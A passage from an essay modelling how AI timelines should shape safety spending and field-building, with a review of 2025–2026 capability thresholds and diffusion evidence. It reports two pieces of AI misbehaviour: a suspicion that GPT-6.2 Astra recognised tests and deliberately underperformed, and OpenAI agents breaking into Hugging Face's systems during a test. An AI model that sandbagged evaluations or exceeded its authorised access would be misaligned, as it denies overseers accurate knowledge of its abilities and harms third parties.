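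The two forecasters mostly agree about the fellowship but could easily reach opposite decisions about the student. Part of the difference comes from their definitions, since Ord is forecasting the larger event.

### Dividing a budget between now and later

A donor can also use the cutoff model to decide how fast to spend. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers what to do with money he made at a technology start-up. He assumes that "After the singularity, my money doesn't matter anymore", where the singularity is the point at which AI transforms everything. If he knew the date, he would donate the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects and he would have better information when making later ones.

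Since he doesn't know the date, he divides the money among the possible dates. Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 10. He spends half the money at 20% a year, as if he had 5 years, and the other half at 10% a year, as if he had 10. He therefore donates 15% of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. If the singularity comes after 5 years, a quarter of the money is left over and worthless. With a full distribution, the share to donate in year *y* is the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over all arrival years *t* from *y* onwards, where *p*(*t*) is the probability of arrival in year *t*. For a median of 7 years, he calculates that he should donate about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

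Dickens lists a slow takeoff among the things he could have added, but he didn't think any of them would improve the answer enough to justify the extra complexity.

In his earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), money can still have value after AGI arrives. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and it is friendly only if donors have by then funded enough safety research, though nobody knows how much is enough. Once a decade, donors decide how much to spend and invest the rest. If AGI is friendly, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money, and if it isn't, everyone dies.

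If the median date is 2050, spending under the best plan in this model peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that, and if it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years. These rates are far below the 20% in Dickens's newer model. The two models differ in many ways, but how they value money left over after AGI seems to be an important difference. In an earlier draft of the 2021 model, such money had no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it.

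In the discussion of the 2021 essay, a reader asked whether the model could deal with people's time instead of money. People can do safety research now, or recruit and train others who will do it later. Dickens supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruitment increased the supply by 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050. On those assumptions, everyone should do field-building until 2050, and the field should then spend about 30% of its labour each decade on research. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

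The plan postpones all research until a date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A field with 1% of the labour it needs has little chance of succeeding if AGI comes soon, so the plan is a bet on a late arrival. Growth is another reason to wait. Leaving aside diminishing returns, a resource that grows by a proportion *g* every year is worth holding for another year if *g* is greater than the chance that arrival makes it useless in that year. Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years is about 4.4% a year, much less than the 20% growth rate. The result depends on that growth rate, and a field can't grow by a fifth every year for decades without running out of suitable people.

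### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, presents a more detailed model that includes both money and the stock of useful work. In the model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Every year the funder can spend on research or on influence and save the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal connections or new laws.

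The model follows three stocks: money *M*, research *R* and influence *I*. With Cook's guesses for the main constants, they change as follows, where *x* is yearly spending on research and *y* is yearly spending on influence:

*dM/dt* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

*dR/dt* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*dI/dt* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Savings grow at the rate *r*, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The small powers on *x* and *y* give diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the yearly gain in research, and doubling the influence budget adds 15%. The *I*^0.3 term makes it easier for a funder who already has influence to gain more. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete to influence AI companies. Cook guessed that a given sum bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

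The last terms represent decay. Half of any influence disappears in about 2.8 years, for instance because another company takes the lead, while research takes about 23 years to lose half its value. If these guesses hold for field-building, an adviser's contacts go stale long before a researcher's methods do.

The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness,

*Z* = [*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

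where *γ* sets how much research matters compared with influence and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. The probability of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*Z* − *m*))).

Here *m* is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Extra work makes little difference when the funder is hopelessly unprepared or already safe, and a large difference in between. The funder then chooses the spending plan that maximises

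*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) *dt*,

over all future times *t*. This takes the chance of success at every possible arrival date, weights it by the probability *p*(*t*) of that date, and adds up the results. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that might make the work irrelevant. It makes a success in 2100 worth about a fifth as much as one in 2022.

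The integral covers many possible arrival dates, but each arrival is still a single moment. If AGI arrives in 2035, only preparedness in 2035 counts, and research finished in 2036 adds nothing.

Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. Difficulty depends mainly on the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which they set at 25% for easy, 10% for medium and 4% for hard. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

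| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

They estimated that funders were then spending no more than 3%. An earlier arrival date raises the best spending rate in every row, because any money the funder still holds at arrival is wasted. The S-shaped curve explains why the effect is strongest when safety is hard. With decades left, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but with only a few years left it has to try at once.

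Compared with spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever, the best plan raises *U* by at least 39% when safety is of medium difficulty and the median date is 2030. The gain is under 2% when safety is hard and the median date is 2050.

The funder may also get a warning shortly before AGI arrives, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder then knows exactly how long is left and can spend part of its savings on last-minute work. An alarm that lets it spend 10% of its money over six months raises *U* by 36%, and one that lets it spend 20% over a year raises *U* by 56%. These gains are large even though Cook assumed that money would buy less in an emergency.

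In the model, an alarm also raises the best spending rate beforehand, although it might seem a good reason to save money for the end. This may be because an alarm works like a larger budget, and richer funders in the model spend a larger share of their money early. *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* rejects the related argument that funders should move resources away from present work because researchers close to the end will know far more about AGI.

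The percentages depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook wrote that he had "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and Corlouer did not necessarily agree with his estimates. The starting budget of $4 billion was soon out of date, because Cook had based it partly on the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after the essay appeared. In the model, halving the budget lowers *U* from 0.317 to 0.219.

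Later that month, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates were still higher than what funders were spending, but far below 35%. He warned that he had used few samples.

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model that more closely matches the choice between field-building and direct work. The funder has a growing stock of things like skilled people and trust, and can use it up to produce direct work, which helps immediately but soon goes out of date. They assumed that the stock grew by 40% a year at first and 20% later, and that direct work lost about two-thirds of its value in two years. At first, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year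 if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030. In every case the heaviest use comes after the most likely arrival year, because the stock is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling.

This resembles Dickens's result about labour and has the same weakness. The distribution Cook and Corlouer used gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. They say a distribution with more weight on those years would inevitably raise the early rate.

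They considered the lack of outside research the biggest weakness of their main model. The model includes only work the funder pays for, although universities and companies also study AI safety. If outsiders did a great deal of this research, the funder's schedule would hardly matter. The model also fixes the arrival date in advance, so the funder can't use its influence to delay AGI.

### What a single date assumes

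Most of these calculations assume that safety work has no value after arrival. Dickens's 2021 model is a partial exception, because leftover money keeps some value if AGI is friendly, but research that comes too late is still useless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished research could also have some value on the day of arrival, because people could direct AI systems capable of research to continue promising projects that humans had begun. Without those projects, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. This works only if people can direct the systems and check their results for a while, which they could not do if the systems took over at once.

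The simple formulas also assume that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens before the date. If the safety field grows, each new person may add less. A commenter on Kidd's post thought that being one researcher among 300 was more useful than being one among 1,500. Each donation may also add less as funding grows, and a reader of Dickens's 2026 essay said he considered how much others would give later. But if money becomes plentiful, people and projects worth funding will be scarce, which would make earlier field-building more valuable. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay expected this to happen soon, as Anthropic employees start to donate their wealth.

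Another assumption is that one date applies to every kind of work. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Their deadline would be when AI systems surpass them at research, which may come years before transformative AI. Another commenter replied that most of the field's influence doesn't come through research, and the first agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications. If they are right, a planner needs a different *T* for a doctorate in machine learning than for a career in government. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that candidates for junior political office are more valuable if AI takes longer, because they need time to rise.

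Finally, a fixed *L* assumes that AI doesn't change how quickly people work in the meantime. Suppose a researcher starts a six-year project five years before transformative AI arrives. The cutoff model gives the project no value. But if AI tools doubled her speed after the second year, she would finish the remaining four years of work in two, a year before arrival. The same tools could also make her project less valuable, if by then anyone could produce the result in a week. Cook and Corlouer assumed that safety research and AI capabilities progress independently, and expected this assumption to make little difference overall. For a slow takeoff, they suggested using the fire alarm to represent a period in which capable AI tools speed up research. They had in mind a final period of months or a couple of years, but AI tools already help researchers, before any fire alarm.

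## How unevenly AI capabilities and their use have advanced

The cutoff model fits best if AI's abilities and effects arrive close together, so that all safety work loses its value at about the same time. Events since mid-2025 allow a partial test of whether they do. AI companies check their models for particular dangerous abilities and announce when a model crosses a threshold, so parts of what a forecaster might call one arrival have separate dates. Surveys and experiments show how far people's use of the models, and the results they get, have kept pace with these abilities.

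### Dangerous abilities, domain by domain

OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with thresholds called High and Critical. These thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's own capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which a model can meet by doubling the pace of the company's progress.

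| Date | Company | Domain | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent treated as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity | First model treated as High |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Biology and chemistry; AI research | Claude Opus 5 at CB-1; research threshold not crossed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra meets Critical |
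| September 2026 | Anthropic | Biology and chemistry; AI research | Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, short of CB-2; research speed in line with the trend |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra meets High |

OpenAI judged its models High in biology in July 2025 and High in self-improvement sixteen months later, with GPT-6.2. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still put all three new models below High for self-improvement in July 2026. Cybersecurity moved from High to Critical in about seven months, while biology has stayed at High. On these dates, someone protecting software from AI attacks had a much earlier deadline than someone preparing for AI-designed pathogens.

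The dates record decisions by companies, though, and those decisions rest on different amounts of evidence. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the High label as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent. The biology date therefore marks when OpenAI could no longer rule out the ability, and the ability itself may have come later.

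OpenAI had much firmer grounds for its Critical judgement in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A model meets it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

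The companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's second cyber tier requires a model to run operations completely on its own while developing new attacks and adapting to stay inside a system. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic judged its late-2026 model Claude Mythos 5.2 to fall short of this. But the research institute Epoch AI scored the publicly available version of that model about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on its general index of capabilities, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models may differ more in hacking than in general ability, but part of the difference between the companies' verdicts probably comes from their definitions.

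AI also keeps improving in a domain after it reaches the top threshold, "Critical". On browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra got a computer to run an attacker's chosen code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Someone whose plans depend on AI failing to break into the best-defended systems may still have some time after AI reaches "Critical".

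### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial from the same summer that OpenAI first used the High label for biology. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use the AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

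The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Models have also improved a great deal since, and a trial of mid-2025 systems can't establish when later ones began to help novices.

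Anthropic's tests with experts gave equally mixed results. Teams of specialists worked for up to 16 hours on a problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for those made with Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility, the quality that matters most for a new weapon, remained low, so abilities advanced at different speeds even within this one domain.

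Outside testers disagree about the latest OpenAI model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and performed below its ability, since OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in it than in GPT-6 Astra. If so, the flat biology results could understate the model's progress, and the gap between biology and cybersecurity could be smaller than it appears.

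### How much AI speeds up AI research

People who expect a sudden arrival watch AI research most closely, because faster research might speed itself up further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded on internal research tasks. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

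The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. If "automated AI research" meant succeeding at least half the time, the date would already have passed for monitoring but not for the other two, even within one company.

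Anthropic's reports changed quickly during 2026. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up research in line with current trends. Weeks or months later, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. METR also thought, without being certain, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate that research.

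When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it still maintained that using the model did not double the pace of its progress. thezvi objects that the point estimate of the speedup was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations gave a factor of 2 or more. METR's estimate of 1.9 is for a newer internal model, not the released one, so the two figures are hard to combine, but both are just below 2.

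The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned public share sale to say that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company "observes or expects" the required acceleration, and it expected future models to provide it. Nobody has yet demonstrated a sustained doubling of AI research speed, but someone dating this milestone could pick late 2026, when Anthropic came to expect it, or a later year in which the company observes it.

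All of these judgements depend heavily on companies assessing themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of the model's users, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The conclusion might still have been right, but a date based on weak evidence can be wrong by months, and several crossings in 2026 were only months apart.

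### Success half the time and success most of the time

The date when AI seems to reach a given level of ability can also shift by years depending on how reliable it has to be. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It most often publishes the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but 27 minutes at 80%.

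OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate and 32 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 was far ahead at 50% and slightly behind at 80%. METR has since changed its tasks and recalculated, so these figures are useful for showing the size of the gap but not for judging current models. The estimates are also uncertain because few of METR's tasks at the time took a person many hours.

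If the length of task a model can complete at 80% reliability doubles every six months, it would take about 20 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, the length the model already completes half the time. A programmer who can check the result and try again may benefit from the model on these longer tasks at 50% reliability. A hospital that has to rely on the first answer would have to wait until reliability reached 80%, and probably far higher.

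### More code than results

Many more people have used AI than have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites an American survey from August 2024 in which 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range amount to a 25% gain per hour of use, so the total depended almost entirely on how many hours people used AI. The survey is more than two years old, and both the hours and the gain per hour have probably risen.

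In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. A firm counts the same whether one clerk used AI to draft an email or the whole company reorganised around it, so the measure shows little about depth of use. The bureau has since asked a broader question, which raised the reported rate. Joining the two series would therefore show a sudden surge that came partly from the new wording.

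How much people use AI varies widely even where everyone has the same tools. At OpenAI in October 2026, the median researcher used AI that would cost an outside customer $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, up 105%. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These figures show only how much researchers use AI and how valuable they believe it is, and OpenAI sells the product they were valuing.

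Software is the clearest example of how a rise in activity can overstate a rise in results. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under every model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

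The factors of eight and about two differ because coding is only part of the job. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, she would finish the same mix of work 1.8 times as fast. If it took up 60%, she would finish 2.1 times as fast. Longer or worse code would lower these figures. Kwa's conclusion is his own, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

Experiments found smaller effects. METR ran trials in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from a later round. It estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers returning from the first study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and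 the interval again included an increase.

But some developers and tasks had dropped out of the later round, and the benefit of AI may have been much larger among them. A developer who expects AI to make a task far quicker has good reason not to enter it in a trial that might forbid AI. The later estimates may therefore be too low, and METR could not say by how much.

Surveys have the opposite weakness. In METR's (2026) survey of AI tool users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the change in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown among its participants. METR had already shown that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable. Respondents forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027, which would be a steady rise rather than a leap.

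### The case that diffusion takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's real-world results will continue to lag behind its abilities for a long time. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on speed: the invention of AI methods, such as large language models; the development of products that use them; and the diffusion of those products through society. A laboratory might discover a much better method overnight, but a hospital would still need a product built for hospitals, proof that it worked, staff trained to use it and rules about who was responsible when it failed.

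Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance claims or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, because complex models are harder to test for every situation they will meet, and regulators such as the American Food and Drug Administration enforce caution. Another possible reason is that newer methods often predict such outcomes little better than the old ones. If so, we may not learn much from the delay about how quickly people would adopt AI that is clearly more capable.

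The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why careful institutions adopt AI slowly. But hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found the problem, so the example also shows AI spreading in a safety-critical sector faster than the evidence justified.

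Their historical example is electricity. The economist Paul David found that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, and much more once they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines. This also meant reorganising work, giving workers more independence and changing how they hired and trained them. Firms could only learn how to do this by experimenting.

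Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar experiments with AI to be slow because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and firms may not want to share private data. Each sector, and sometimes each company, would have to learn separately. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes on public roads.

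They also doubt that automating many tasks would produce a sudden jump in growth, because a task accounts for less of the economy as AI makes it cheaper. They add in AI Snake Oil that the weakest sector would limit long-term growth. For instance, patients would still wait a long time for new drugs if AI sped up drug discovery but not clinical trials.

Diffusion could also finish at different times in different countries. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most six to twelve months behind American ones in quality in 2025, but they considered China significantly behind in digitisation, cloud computing and training workers to use AI. One country might feel the main economic effects years after another, even if both had access to similar models from the start.

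### Signs of faster diffusion

The growth of AI companies is the most obvious evidence against a delay of decades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in the first eight months of 2025. American adults also took up generative AI faster than personal computers. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% were using generative AI. The figure for computers was 20% within three years.

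Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a personal computer was expensive. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use. Their reply is a good objection to evidence from user numbers but a weaker one to evidence from revenue, since companies that pay for AI by the amount of text it processes pay more as they use it more deeply. The rapid rise in use among OpenAI's researchers also suggests that depth of use can grow quickly.

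Software developers and AI researchers have the best conditions for adopting AI. They already work on computers, they can test the output and usually undo a mistake, and some of them build the tools. We should expect their work to change first, but how fast it changes is weak evidence of how fast the work of nurses or judges will change. Very fast change in a few sectors is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that useful products will reach different kinds of work at very different times.

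The dispute is more about how fast the rest of the economy will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in early 2025, before agents could do several hours of programming unaided. If later agents can learn a firm's unwritten habits by working in it, they might shorten the kind of experimenting that took factories decades. The best place to look for this would be firms outside software, where productivity would be better evidence than the number of subscriptions they buy.

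### How historians re-dated the industrial revolution

Scholars have also disputed the dates of the industrial revolution, which Karnofsky and many others use as a yardstick for transformative AI. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist W. W. Rostow argued that a country's economy "takes off" within about two decades. He put Britain's take-off between 1783 and 1802, and expected investment to rise during a take-off from 5% or less of national income to more than 10%.

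Estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962) seemed to support a sharp acceleration around that time. N. F. R. Crafts revised them in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985). The table shows average growth per year.

| Period | Total output, Deane and Cole | Total output, Crafts | Output per person, Deane and Cole | Output per person, Crafts |
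|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Output per person would double in about 43 years at the older rate for 1801–1831, but would take more than 130 years at Crafts's rate. Crafts also found that investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 8% in 1801 and nearly 12% in 1831, so the doubling that Rostow had placed within two decades took about seventy years.

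Much of the revision came from how economists combined industries. The cotton industry grew very quickly, but in the 1770s it was a small part of British industry, and many larger trades changed slowly. An index that gives cotton too much weight overstates the growth of the whole economy. A planner could make the same mistake today by assuming that everything is changing as fast as AI companies are.

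Crafts's figures left little evidence of a national take-off, but they did not disprove the industrial revolution, because they did not change the dates when the new machines and factories appeared. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hide radical changes in particular regions and in the work of women and children. A Lancashire weaver might have lost his living within a few years while the national growth rate hardly changed.

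Britain also had to govern industrialization long before it was obvious in national output figures. Parliament passed its first law on the working conditions of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, after a period in which output per person had grown by about a third of a percent a year, by Crafts's estimate. A reformer who waited for strong national growth as a sign that the transformation had arrived would have been too late for that law and several later ones.

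The comparison with steam power is limited because companies can copy an AI system far more quickly than mill owners could build steam engines. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up research also see no reason for it to follow a nineteenth-century timetable. The history is better evidence that people misjudge how a transition unfolds, even long afterwards, than that the AI transition will be slow.

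### What would count against gradual arrival

The view that transformative AI will arrive gradually would become harder to defend if several domains crossed serious thresholds within a few months of each other. OpenAI's threshold announcements have come closer together. It announced High capability in cybersecurity seven months after High in biology, and Critical in cybersecurity seven months after that. High in self-improvement followed only eleven weeks later. Anthropic announced that it expected to meet its own AI research threshold at around the same time.

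Biology could be next. OpenAI has begun working through four representative scenarios to prepare for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology, thezvi reports. If a model reached that threshold, or Anthropic's CB-2, by the spring of 2027, AI would have passed major thresholds in cybersecurity, AI research and biology within about eight months. A planner would then have good reason to use one date for dangerous abilities, even if the economic effects were still years away.

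Release dates may also explain part of the clustering. Companies usually publish their judgements when they launch a model, so abilities that developed months apart can seem to arrive on the same day. The thresholds also measure different things. A jump in every domain's scores from one model to the next would be stronger evidence that abilities advance together, but GPT-6.2 Astra improved at exploiting browser flaws and at AI research while most of its biology results barely moved.

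Even if AI improves suddenly at each separate task, the overall change could still be gradual. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi describes the latest score as a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful at a given task. If many tasks jump like this in different years, the change will be abrupt for a worker in one of them but gradual for the economy as a whole.

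Slow diffusion also gives less protection against accidents than against job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits and risks of AI to come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to adopt them. For that kind of harm, the relevant date was when the ability first existed inside a laboratory, however long wider adoption might take.

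## What changes when the value of safety work declines over years

A planner can describe a transition that takes years by replacing the sudden drop in the cutoff model with a value curve, *w*(*s*), which gives the value of a unit of safety work in year *s* relative to the same work before the transition. If *w*(2033) is 0.6, a month spent advising a government in 2033 does 60% as much good as a month of the same work before the transition.

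Let *L* now stand for the calendar year in which a project's benefits begin, rather than the number of years until then. A training programme that yields *b* every year from *L* onwards is worth

*b* × ∫ *w*(*s*) *ds*, over all years *s* from *L* onwards,

which is *b* times the area under the curve to the right of *L*. The area comes out in years of full benefit, so two years at half value count as one. A project that delivers its whole benefit *B* at once is worth *B* × *w*(*L*).

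The cutoff model is the special case in which *w* is 1 until the arrival date and 0 after it. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes late plans as "significantly disrupted", which would fit a curve that drops to some level above 0.

### An eight-year fall

The following example is an original illustration with assumed numbers, not anyone's forecast. One planner assumes that transformative AI arrives in 2034 and that safety work is worthless from then on. Another expects the value of safety work to fall in a straight line, from its full level in 2030 to nothing in 2038. Each year means 1 January of that year. Both planners put the middle of the change in 2034, but they value steady projects differently, in years of full benefit:

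| Project matures in | Sudden arrival in 2034 | Linear fall, 2030–2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5 | 5 |
| 2032 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2034 | 0 | 1 |
| 2036 | 0 | 0.25 |

The falling curve is at 0.75 in 2032 and reaches zero six years later, so the remaining area is a triangle of ½ × 6 × 0.75, or 2.25 years. The project that matures in 2029 gets one full year plus a triangle worth four more. Its total is 5 years, the same as under a sudden arrival, because it recovers between 2034 and 2038 what it loses between 2030 and 2034.

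The same subtraction works for a fall of any length. Suppose the fall lasts *D* years and a project matures *u* years into it. The remaining triangle has an area of (*D* − *u*)²/2*D*. A cutoff in the middle of the fall gives the project *D*/2 − *u* years if it matures in the first half, and nothing if it matures later. The gain from using the curve instead of the cutoff is therefore

*u*²/2*D* in the first half of the fall, and (*D* − *u*)²/2*D* in the second.

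Both expressions equal *D*/8 for a project maturing midway through the decline, and the gain is smaller for all other projects. An eight-year decline can therefore add at most one year of full benefit, and a twenty-year decline at most two and a half. The gain can be larger if the decline has a different shape. For example, if the value of safety work halved at once, stayed there for *D* years and then vanished, a project maturing in the middle would gain *D*/4. No curve that never rises can give a larger gain, provided the planner sets the cutoff so that early projects have the same value under both models.

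For one-off projects, the cutoff can overstate or understate the value of the work. A report that reaches a minister in 2033 keeps its whole value under a 2034 cutoff, but only 62.5% of it under the linear fall. One that arrives in 2036 is worthless under the cutoff, but keeps a quarter of its value under the linear fall. The error can be as large as half of *B* just before and just after the cutoff date.

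### Why a gradual fall resembles an uncertain date

Now suppose instead that arrival will be sudden and is equally likely to happen at any moment between 2030 and 2038. The chance that it hasn't happened yet is 75% in 2032, 50% in 2034 and 25% in 2036, the same as the heights of the linear curve in those years.

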